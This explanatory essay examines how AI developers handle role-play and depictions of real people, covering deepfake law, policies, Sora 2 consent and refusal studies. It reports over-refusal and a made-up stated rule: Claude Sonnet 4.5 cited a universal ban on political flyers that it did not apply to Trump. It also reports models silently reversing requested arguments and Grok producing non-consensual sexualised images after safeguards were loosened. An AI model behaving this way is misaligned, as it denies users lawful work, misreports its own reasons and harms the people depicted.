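The FTC began with warning letters from its chairman to large companies including Apple, Meta and X, according to Developments Today's *A federal anti-deepfake regime is moving from statute to platform enforcement*. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that the agency also wrote to 12 "nudify" websites, which use AI to undress people in photographs, and urged them to "immediately come into compliance". The FTC's template for these letters states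 that they are not a formal finding that a site has broken the law. In September 2026, the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still inviting the public to report platforms that missed the deadline. The first person convicted under the Act was a 37-year-old man from Columbus, Ohio, who had used more than 120 AI platforms and models, according to Developments Today.

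A model that refuses to make a sexual image of someone protects that person more than any takedown, because a removal request comes too late to prevent the first humiliation. In 48 hours the image can reach everyone the victim knows, and a slightly edited copy is no longer identical to the one reported.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, xAI's chatbot, showed how quickly a permissive model can produce such images. In December 2025 xAI gave all users tools for generating and editing images. People on X could then post a request under a stranger's photograph, and Grok would put her in a bikini or a sexual pose. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week between Christmas and New Year. According to Computer Weekly, it found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The Center for Countering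 Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample to estimate that there were at least 23,000 sexualised images of children, a figure that Vergnolle (2026) cites in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. The company then limited image generation to paying users. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the limit "simply made that generation profitable", and that the company removed standard safeguards, advertised a "spicy mode", and instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and not to treat words like "teenage" as necessarily meaning underage. The company, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on its services. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood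 of sexualised images* (2026) reports that the company has also sued users over such images at least three times.

In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed X's assurance that Grok's account could no longer make intimate images of people, but kept the investigation open (Ofcom, 2026). In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. However, Reuters reported that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said that the person had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content. Meanwhile, the Labour MP Jess Asato had asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*,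 2026).

The European Commission was also still investigating X in early December. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and thinks Europe may need to enforce existing rules more than it needs new ones. Since 2 December, however, a new rule in the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the ban if its system is intended for this, or if the result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken adequate safety measures. This is a sensible standard for general models, because a provider doesn't break the ban every time a user gets around a serious safeguard.

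A law against nudification tools can also be too broad. Minnesota banned them, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns the apps and Grok's part in the scandal but considers the statute "ridiculously overbroad". A model should not make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person who has not consented, and a developer that refuses to allow them would block hardly any legitimate use.

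### Sexual text about real adults

None of these measures would help the actor in request 7. The FTC's letters refer to "intimate visual depictions", and the European ban lists images, video and audio. The NO FAKES Act denies its exclusions to sexually explicit material, but that provision applies only to digital replicas. If the user posted the entire chat on a public forum, the actor could not use the Take It Down Act to have it removed.

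Criminal law rightly stops there, for much the same reasons that digital replica laws should exclude text. A written scene also does not seem to expose a person's body the way a realistic image does. A developer can still refuse things that a legislature should not forbid.

The main argument for refusing is that people should control their own sexuality, including who offers it to others. In request 7, the actor has not consented, but a company supplies a character with her name that agrees to whatever the user wants, for as long as the user wants. Such a chat can also give the user practice in ignoring a refusal, as happened in Vanniall's test of Muse.

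One objection with some force is that people have always had sexual fantasies about actors, and few people think the actors should be able to stop them. If the user wrote the same scene in a diary, it would be hard to say what the actor had lost. A chat that nobody else sees likewise takes no private information from her and does not change what anyone believes about her. The link to stalking is as unproven here as it is for romantic companions, and the Massachusetts stalker caused harm by letting strangers use his bots.

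But unlike a diary, the model writes most of the words, and the company usually earns money from them. That makes request 7 more like a sexual service under the actor's name than a daydream. Users could request the same service using the name of a former girlfriend, or of a colleague they would see at work the next morning. If the model refuses, the user loses fairly little, since it can still play an invented actor with the same sort of charm. The user loses only the real actor's identity, which she did not agree to let them use.

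Models should refuse to write explicit scenes meant to arouse in which an identifiable living adult takes part without having agreed to be depicted. A rule against every sexual sentence about a real adult would go too far. It would block ridicule that happens to mention sex, such as the *Hustler* parody, and accounts of real events, such as a summary of a politician's affair or a woman's account, written with a model's help, of a man who assaulted her.

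A model should never produce sexual content about a real person under 18, in text or any other form, whatever the user says about fiction or consent. The same rule applies to a story that makes a 16-year-old star a few years older or portrays an adult celebrity as a teenager. If the model does not know whether someone is an adult, it should assume they are not.

The model should therefore refuse request 7 and offer an invented character. Changing the name is not enough if the films, the former husband and the catchphrase still identify the actor. By the *Esra* test of recognition, the model is still playing her if people who know her work would recognize her without research. An actor can license a sexual chatbot of herself if the company gives the developer proof of her consent, as in request 4.

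Explicit scenes in the pop group romance (request 2) are harder to judge. The reader doesn't interact with a character, but a posted story reaches far more people than a private chat, and one of them may be the singer. The model should write the love story and leave the explicit scenes to the fan, who can write them without its help. Some writers will reasonably resent this, since such scenes are lawful and their community has accepted them for years.

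## What AI developers' rules permit and refuse

A developer's own rules can be stricter than any law. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits "erotic chats" altogether, so the user in request 7 could not have a sexual chat with Claude, Anthropic's model, even if the actor were invented. Anthropic wrote that policy for its customers and can suspend those who break it. Anthropic and OpenAI also each publish a long document about how the model itself should behave. These rules matter only if the companies can get their software to follow them, and companies have often failed to do that with imitations of celebrities.

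### What the usage policies prohibit

Anthropic's current policy, dated November 2026, prohibits impersonating real people to attribute content to them falsely, to mislead an audience about where content came from, or to convince people that they are talking to a human. Anthropic adds that this does not prohibit "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". All three purposes involve deception, so the rule does not prohibit openly fictional text personas.

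But the parody exemption applies only to the impersonation rule. Another clause forbids customers to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass" anyone, with no exception for satire. A good spoof of a head of government usually humiliates its target. Anthropic presumably meant to prevent bullying, but a satirist who read the whole policy could not be sure that it allows request 1.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "impersonation" in the same line as fraud, scams and spam, without defining it. A separate clause prohibits using someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". This clause applies only if the person hasn't consented and the result could be mistaken for real, so a cartoon of a senator needs no permission. The policies include no explicit exception for parody. Absurd parody doesn't need one because it confuses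 nobody, but deadpan satire in realistic video would probably break the rule.

The likeness clause is at least a year old, since it was in OpenAI's *Usage policies* on 3 October 2025. OpenAI was concerned about imitation in text even earlier. According to the policy's changelog, the company clarified in February 2021 that customers could not build tweet or Instagram generators.

The table applies the two policies, as worded, to the seven test requests.

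| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Press conference spoof | Allowed if clearly disclosed, subject to the clause on humiliation | Allowed, unless it is campaign material |
| 2. Pop group romance | Allowed as disclosed fiction, without explicit scenes | Allowed, though explicit scenes may count as "non-consensual intimate content" |
| 3. Singer chatbot | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| 4. Psychologist bot | Depends on disclosure, her legal rights and, for treatment advice, review by a qualified person | Prohibited if the advice requires a licence and no licensed professional is involved |
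| 5. Senator's confession | Allowed if clearly disclosed as parody | Prohibited if viewers could think it real |
| 6. Pay talk | Allowed | Allowed |
| 7. Actor sex chat | Prohibited, as with any erotic chat | Unclear, because the policy does not define "non-consensual intimate content" |

The main disagreement is over request 5. Anthropic gives a clear label much more weight than it would have under the NO FAKES Act, while OpenAI considers whether the video could still confuse people. OpenAI's rule is better for realistic video because viewers often miss labels.

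The strictest rules that apply to request 4 require a licensed professional's involvement, and they would apply equally if the psychologist were invented. Neither policy mentions the right of publicity, but both companies tell customers to obey the law, and Anthropic specifically prohibits violating other people's intellectual property rights.

OpenAI also prohibits political campaigning, so a comedian may request the press conference spoof but an opposition party's press officer may not. The model usually cannot identify which of them is making the request.

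Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI is close to Anthropic's. It prohibits impersonating a living or dead person without disclosure in order to deceive, and lets Google make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 prohibited violating people's publicity rights and depicting them pornographically, so a rule was already in place when Grok produced sexualised images a year later. Meta's ban on "direct impersonation" did not stop its celebrity bots, and Character.AI removed the chatbot of Jennifer Crecente only after her family complained.

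### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a new version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new and previous versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that how the model ranks instructions was essentially unchanged.

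OpenAI's instructions take priority over those of the business that built the product, which take priority over the user's. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that a business or user can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast them, which it should generally do despite a default against abuse. That example is little help with role-play of real people, because the user who asks for the insults is also their target, whereas the head of government in request 1 has not asked to be roasted.

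Truthfulness is also a default that only an explicit instruction can override. The employee in request 6 gives such an instruction by setting up the rehearsal. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, a later message from the same person replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. If the employee then asks, "Seriously, is my boss likely to say this?", the model should stop playing the boss and answer as itself.

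The same ranking offers less protection in request 3, where the builder's instructions outrank the stranger's. A business can explicitly override defaults, so the ranking alone would not stop a builder from making the model insist that it was the singer. That protection has to come from a fixed rule or from the usage policies' ban on impersonation.

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, lets a business give Claude a different name and personality, but says Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. It does not count role-play that the user set up as lying. Whether the user set up the fiction is the right distinction for a text persona, since the employee did and the singer's fan did not.

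Anthropic's usage policy also requires chatbots that talk to the public to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each session or somewhere in the product's interface. The labels on "Big sis Billie" would have satisfied this low minimum, and Bue still set out to meet her. The constitution's rule about sincere questions would have protected him better, because it applies to the bot's answer when a user asks.

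Some rules in the Model Spec affect role-play without mentioning real people. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a fixed rule in October 2025 that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model, even if they see it as a companion. The rule would apply to a fan who wanted a nightly conversation with a singer as his girlfriend, whether the singer was real or invented. Two months later OpenAI added principles for teenagers, under which the model should refuse sexualised or violent "immersive roleplay" with them.

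The October 2026 version also has a section on memory. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes the section's example, in which a woman once told the model that she was pregnant and the model should not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. The same principle should protect the boss in request 6. If the employee later asks for a sketch for the boss's leaving party, the model should leave out what it learned about his temper during the rehearsal.

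Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Spec because their answers are obvious, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. The criticism holds where living people are concerned, since a model should obviously refuse the singer chatbot. Satirists and fan writers would learn more from a published answer on whether a model should create an image of a president endorsing an opponent, or write an explicit scene in a story about an adult pop star.

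### How a rule becomes a reply

Developers teach a model their rules mainly by training it on examples of good and bad replies and by scoring its own attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" and gives several reasons. Training can lag behind a new version of the rules or accidentally teach something that contradicts them, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For instance, a model that declines fake confessions by senators might have learned to refuse any request that names a senator, and would then also decline the press conference spoof.

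In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The tests cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples of each. They can show whether a model has broadly learned a rule, but they are less informative about unusual requests, such as deadpan political satire.

Even a well-trained model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use", as OpenAI puts it. According to OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, when a business connects a model to its own software, the model can't tell whether messages come from the business or from a member of the public. It may therefore be unable to tell the builder testing the singer bot from the stranger who believes it is real.

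A role-play that runs for weeks could lose the message in which the user set up the fiction, because ChatGPT shortens conversations that are too long for the model to process and favours the newest and most relevant parts. The model would then process a long exchange between a user and a singer, with nothing to show that it began as a game. A product that offers long role-play should keep a permanent note of the original set-up.

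Companies add other controls around the model, each of which uses different information.

| Control | Information it uses | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The conversation, as far as the model can see it | The user's real purpose and where the output will go |
| Instructions from the business | The product's purpose, its audience and any consent obtained in advance | What a particular user will ask |
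| Classifier | The prompt, the output or both | Earlier context, the eventual audience and facts outside the chat |
| Name or face filter | A match with a list or reference image | The purpose of the request, and anyone not on the list |
| Removal after a complaint | The published item and the complainant's account | Private chats, and items nobody has reported |

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that estimates whether a prompt or an output breaks a rule. It can block a request before the main model answers, or block the finished answer. Classifiers are fast and hard to persuade, which helps when a user has persuaded the main model to break a rule. But they make mistakes, and Anthropic tells customers that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy.

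Name filters are cruder. A filter that blocks a senator's name stops a fake confession, but it also stops a summary of her voting record and a letter to her office. It misses a request that describes her without naming her. A face filter that checks the finished picture can catch that request, but it needs a reference image of her. Neither filter protects private individuals, such as the boss in request 6, because they aren't on the filters' lists.

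A more reliable method for voice is to limit what the product can do. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule from the February 2025 version of the spec that the model should always use its preset voice. A model that follows this rule can speak a comic monologue written for a famous actor, but it will not sound like him. The developer doesn't have to work out who the actor is or what the user intends, but the rule also excludes harmless impressions, including one of a user who wants to hear their own voice.

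Since a model has so little information about purpose, the business that builds a product can often check it better. In request 4, for example, the company can show the developer the psychologist's consent before launch. Nobody can do this when a user types a name into a general chatbot.

A model can also refuse only part of a request. In September 2025 OpenAI changed the refusal style in the Model Spec to "safe completion", which it expected to make replies near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent. For the senator's confession, the model could write the comic script and explain why it will not make the realistic video.

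### Sora 2 and consent

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model, with a social app on 30 September 2025. The app's rules for showing real people depended on whether they had agreed to appear, rather than on the video's purpose. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves so that OpenAI could check their identity, then chose who could use their likeness. They could later withdraw permission and remove videos. The app was supposed to block other living people, but it allowed dead historical figures.

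The Sora 2 rule went further than OpenAI's earlier guidance by requiring permission for even a friendly new video of a living person. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) required explicit consent for editing a picture or video of a real person. For new images and videos, it prohibited certain purposes, such as impersonation and harassment.

The rule failed almost at once for Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*. Users made videos with his voice and likeness without his consent, and he took the matter to SAG-AFTRA. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported that on 20 October he and OpenAI issued a joint statement with the union, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association. OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards and promised to deal with complaints quickly.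 Since the launch rule already required Cranston's consent, OpenAI needed working filters rather than a new rule.

The launch rules did allow videos of Martin Luther King Jr. Users made demeaning ones, and in mid-October OpenAI paused all depictions of King at his estate's request. Relatives of Robin Williams and George Carlin also objected to videos of the two men. In a joint statement with the King estate, OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likenesses are used. It also let representatives of other dead people ask for the same treatment.

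King's case matters for living people because OpenAI stated the principle broadly. The estate had complained about degrading videos, but the pause also covered a respectful one made for a history lesson. If applied to living people, the principle would give a serving senator control over every realistic video of herself, including accurate reconstructions of things she did in public.

According to dig.watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, OpenAI published a more detailed overview of the safeguards on 23 March 2026, covering likeness controls, filters for harmful content and tools for reporting videos. Every video carried visible and invisible signs of its origin, as well as metadata in C2PA, an industry standard for recording how a file was made. That week OpenAI also announced it was closing the app. Sora therefore provides only about six months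 of experience with a consent system, and OpenAI spent much of that time repairing the first version.

### Opt-in, opt-out and complaints

Sora 2 had an opt-in rule for living people, which allowed them to be depicted only if they agreed. OpenAI had earlier used an opt-out system for still images. When it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it let users depict adult public figures unless those figures opted out. A complaint system also allows depictions at first, but it deals with them one at a time.

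Opt-in is by far the best of the three for private individuals. Someone's former girlfriend, for example, will not know which companies make video models, let alone have registered an objection with each. Unlike a ticked box, a live recording also gives the company some evidence that the person agreeing is the person depicted.

People who agree to appear in AI-generated videos may still object to what a particular video shows them doing. A user who lets friends make videos of him may expect to be shown skiing, and instead be shown confessing to a theft. Sora 2 let people remove such a video, but only after somebody had made it. Narrower permissions, such as allowing comedy but not politics, would help, but the company would then have to classify each video, which requires some of the judgement that consent was supposed to avoid.

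Opt-out is more defensible for public figures, who usually have agents or staff to watch for new products. It preserves more speech, since most politicians will never object. But those who do must send each company a separate request, and someone has to check that it is genuine. The company also needs to recognise the people it has promised to exclude. A list of names will block other people who share them, while a reliable face filter requires the company to keep a record of the faces of people who asked to be excluded.

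The advantage of complaints over both alternatives is that a reviewer can look at the finished video, its caption and the audience's reaction, none of which was available when the user typed the prompt. This suits parody, which depends heavily on the result. But a complaint comes too late to prevent the harm from a sexual image, and it doesn't help with a private chat that the person portrayed will never see.

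Complaint systems also favour people with influence. Cranston had the support of a union and two of the largest agencies in Hollywood, and obtained a public statement within three weeks of the app's launch. A dentist whose patient had made a similar video would have had only a reporting button. Companies can narrow this gap by publishing how quickly they answer complaints from people without representatives.

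Developers can combine these systems, and it would be a mistake to choose one for everything a model can produce. A developer could require opt-in for realistic video and voice, rely on complaints for cartoons and published text, and refuse sexual images without waiting for a complaint.

### Consent as a veto

The strongest objection to consent rules is that they let powerful people veto criticism. A senator could approve a flattering video by her own campaign and deny the same tool to a satirist. In *De Havilland*, the court refused to give people a veto over how films and television portray them, but an AI company can choose to give them one. If every large developer did so, the senator would have a veto over AI videos of herself that no US court would give her over a novel.

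Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, let all Sora users put him in their videos, and one that spread widely showed him stealing computer chips from a shop. His permission shows that some powerful people will consent to mockery, but he could have withdrawn it whenever the jokes began to hurt. The people who most deserve satire are probably less likely to allow it.

Supporters of consent can reply that the veto covers only one medium. A satirist whom Sora turned away could still write a sketch, draw the senator, hire an impressionist or edit real footage, and anyone can criticise her in plain words. Realistic video is more persuasive mainly because viewers feel that they are watching the real person, which also makes it dangerous. This reply is convincing for a solemn fake confession to bribery.

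The argument for a strict opt-in rule is less convincing when the video is obviously absurd. Christopher Kohls's mock advertisement needed something like Kamala Harris's voice to work, and few viewers could have taken the script for a real one. A strict opt-in rule would block it along with the fake confession. Such a rule is easy to apply and avoids arguments about what counts as funny, but it also blocks some legitimate political speech. Whether that is acceptable depends on how freely the developer allows other forms of satire. If the developer also blocks cartoon versions, the satirist loses much more than realism.

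Consent requirements should not extend to text, because a head of government could then forbid a spoof press conference. OpenAI's likeness clause avoids this problem by applying only when the person has not consented and the use could cause confusion, but the company's statement with the King estate does not include the confusion condition. Developers should keep that condition, and should not let public officials use a complaint or an opt-out list to remove an obvious caricature.

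## The argument for refusing every request, and what refusal costs

A developer could avoid most of these judgements with a blanket refusal, a rule that its model declines all role-play of identifiable living people, whatever the purpose. At its strongest, the case for such a rule rests on five premises:

1. The person portrayed has not consented, and it is that person who suffers if something goes wrong.
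2. The model cannot check why the user wants the role-play or who will see it.
3. Anyone can copy the output in seconds and remove the label that made it honest.
4. Users can write their own parody, so they lose little when a model refuses.
5. A simple rule is easier to enforce than one that depends on judgement, and users will find it harder to argue their way around.

If all five are true, answering carries a small risk of serious harm to someone who never agreed to it, while almost nothing is lost by refusing. A model should then refuse even if the great majority of requests are harmless.

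### How well the premises hold up

Most of the people that models imitate have not consented, but biographers, reporters and novelists don't need consent to portray someone either. Requiring it for text would give politicians a veto over jokes about them. A realistic voice or face is different because audiences treat it as a record of the person. Refusing every request would also block role-play that the person has agreed to, such as when a lecturer wants her students to question a model playing her.

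A model can be ignorant of the user's purpose in any task, including role-play. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The report quotes Claude Opus 4.1 declining to write a flyer criticising the Chinese government, partly because such material could "be used in ways I cannot predict or control". The same is true of a letter of complaint. A model can usually judge from the words themselves whether a text would mislead a reader, but it often can't judge whether a cloned voice would mislead a listener, because a few harmless-sounding sentences may be all that a telephone scammer needs.

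Copying a real person is a serious problem in voice and video, but a hoaxer who wants a false quotation can type one without a model. A model makes it easier to produce thousands of different false quotations, but a developer can look for accounts that ask for thousands instead of refusing everyone who asks for one.

The claim that users can write parody themselves undermines the worry about copying. If anyone can easily write a spoof, anyone can also write a fake statement, so refusing text requests deprives users of little and prevents little harm. The claim is only partly true, though. Some people have a good comic idea but can't write well or are working in their second language, and the employee in request 6 can't rehearse a conversation about pay alone. Very few people can make a realistic video of a senator without AI, so refusing to make one deprives users of more but also prevents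 more harm.

A blanket rule would also forbid ordinary ghostwriting. If a press officer asked for a first-person draft statement for the minister she works for, the model would have to refuse, because it would be writing as an identifiable living person. The developer could make an exception for authorised drafts, but then the model would have to guess about consent and purpose, which the blanket rule was meant to avoid.

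Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model follows it, either. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested models against their developers' published guidelines, with each developer's own model as the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied 84% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 64%. Both models are old now. The researchers also included difficult prompts, so everyday compliance was probably higher.

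Refusal matters most for pictures, but models enforce it least reliably there. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that handle both text and pictures on a large set of risky requests, most of them unrelated to role-play. GPT-5 produced unsafe material in 26% of the tests that asked for a picture from a written prompt, but in 6% of those that asked for text.

| Premise | Text | Voice | Realistic video |
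|---|---|---|---|
| No consent | True, but writers rarely need it | Holds if listeners would recognise the voice | Holds |
| Unknown purpose | Weak, since the words can be judged | Holds | Holds |
| Easy copying | Weak, since anyone can type a fake | Holds | Holds |
| Users can do it themselves | Partly true: a spoof, but not a live rehearsal | Mostly false | False |
| Simple to enforce | False, because of ghostwriting and shared names | Partly true: a product can offer only preset voices | Partly true, but safeguards fail more often |

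The argument for refusing every request holds for realistic video and recognisable voices even if refusal has drawbacks, but for text it depends on premises that are mostly weak or false.

### The "David Mayer" block

A developer that didn't trust its model to apply a blanket rule could add a filter that reacts to names. ChatGPT had such a filter in 2024, though OpenAI did not build it to stop role-play. In late November, users found that whenever the chatbot was about to write "David Mayer", it stopped, deleted what it had written and displayed an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect.

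Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the filter to complaints about false statements. ChatGPT had wrongly claimed that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed other people's misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false claims. His name was probably the first added to the filter. Turley, whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment, said he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

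Nobody established which David Mayer the filter was supposed to protect, if any. OpenAI first suggested that ChatGPT might withhold some information for privacy reasons, then said a tool had flagged the name by mistake, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). The company unblocked the name within days, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still triggered the error.

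The filter affected everyone who shared a name on the list. As Ars Technica pointed out, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter also gave people a new way to disrupt others' work. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. The block did not apply to businesses and programmers who used OpenAI's models through its developer interface. The list contained about half a dozen names, but a blanket rule enforced this way would have to list every living person somebody might imitate.

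### How often models refuse

Over-refusal, or declining a lawful and harmless request, has become much less common. In 2024, most chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts in a free-speech test described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. The think tank behind the test, The Future of Free Speech, later tried more than 500 prompts on eight chatbots, and its *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) reported that refusals had declined. By September 2026, the six models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) had nearly perfect scores on the classic over-refusal tests, so developers can no longer learn much from those tests.

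Refusals of political requests have become fairly rare too. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured refusal rates in May 2026 with matched requests from opposing political sides. GPT-5.5 refused 1% of requests, Claude Opus 4.7 3%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8% and Grok 4.3 10%.

Few of these tests include jokes about real people. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) includes a request for a humorous picture of a well-known political figure "while respecting their rights". LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-R1-14B both declined because the picture might be disrespectful. Both models are small and old, so the example shows the mistake but not how common it is today.

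The best evidence on ridicule of named leaders comes from a test the Oversight Board ran in March 2026. The Board asked ten models from six companies for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places, and repeated each request five times. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board counted a limerick without criticism as a refusal. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones.

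Refusal rates differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing. GPT-5.2 refused requests about permissive places (23%) about as often as requests about restrictive ones (24%), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% and 59% respectively. The table shows how many flyers three of the models wrote about particular leaders, out of five attempts.

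| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, US | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| King Charles III, UK | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 0 | 1 | 0 |

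A flyer or limerick about a leader is not role-play, so these rates don't apply directly to the press conference spoof in request 1. But the spoof also ridicules a named leader, and a model that won't write a limerick about Xi seems unlikely to write his comic press conference. The spoof is probably closer to the limericks, which most models refused less often than the flyers. The Board sent its requests through developers' interfaces with the cloud companies' extra content filters switched off, so people using an ordinary chatbot might get different results.

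### Uneven refusals

In one refusal to write a flyer about Erdoğan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited a rule against targeting world leaders that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers about Trump. The Oversight Board found no sign of such a rule, and warns that a model's stated reasons don't reliably explain why it refused. A user in Brisbane who wanted a flyer about Xi could not easily discover that the supposedly universal rule did not protect Trump.

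Local law can't explain the whole pattern. Taiwan protects political speech well, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The model may have learned to treat anything connected with China as sensitive, but the Board could not determine the cause.

Some other models refuse most often when asked about politics in their developers' own countries. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of refusals to describe political figures, found that the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refused very often when asked in Russian. Some models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, though many models showed no preference for their own country's politicians.

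Models sometimes make these refusals even when they can tell safe criticism from dangerous criticism. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) had Chinese models judge whether items of political criticism would mobilise people to act together. Three of the models, taken together, refused 20.6% of the items they had labelled non-mobilising. The estimate is provisional, because the models labelled the items in Chinese but refused them in English. If it is right, a blunter rule would ignore distinctions that the models can already make.

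Evidence of unequal treatment by party is weaker. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on Wikipedia material between July and September 2025. Among political figures, Joe Biden drew the most refusals, followed by Donald Trump and then Kamala Harris, which doesn't suggest a simple preference for either party. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used invented biographies instead of real politicians and found that models declined the same question more often when the biography suggested a conservative. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, refusal rates varied by 13 points with the persona's ideology, but 17 with its race. Among newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 17.9% of such questions and GPT-6 Luna declined 2.4%.

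Refusal counts also leave out cases where a model argues the opposite of what the user asked for. When Princeton researchers working with The Future of Free Speech asked for social media posts against a view, some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time. A satirist would notice a refusal, but someone posting in a second language might not notice that the model had reversed the argument.

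A model that applied a blanket rule perfectly would treat all leaders equally by refusing jokes about Trump as well as those about Xi. This would hardly help people who want to make such jokes.

### Lawful uses that a blanket rule would stop

Satire is the most obvious loss, since US law protects much of it. Drama would suffer too. A playwright writing a play about a serving prime minister needs the prime minister to speak, and under a blanket rule the model could draft the stage directions but none of the prime minister's lines.

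Rehearsal is harder to replace. A reporter who is about to interview a minister can ask a model to answer as he usually does, including his evasions, and practise her follow-up questions. She would have to check any claims against the public record, but an invented minister would have no record to draw on. Teachers would lose less, because a class can question a living economist's theory through a model that answers in the third person, though the discussion may be duller.

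Lawyers already rehearse appeals in moot courts, where someone plays the judges. Wealthy clients can pay former judges to do it, while other lawyers practise in front of a mirror. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) used 62 cases from the first half of 2024 to test whether models could play US Supreme Court justices. They gave each model the facts of a case, the legal question, the transcript so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and asked it for that justice's question.

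People judging realism preferred the best simulator's questions in about 56% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and the justices' real words in 41%. The real remarks included a lot of routine procedure, so this doesn't mean the model was a better judge. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the legal issues the real justices had raised. But the simulated justices were far too agreeable. When an advocate was rude or broke courtroom rules, even the best models objected less than 40% of the time.

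The researchers did not test whether practice with the models made anyone a better advocate, or whether an unnamed judge would have worked as well, so the benefit of naming the justices is unproven. But naming them does no obvious harm, since a private practice session deceives nobody and takes no work from the justices.

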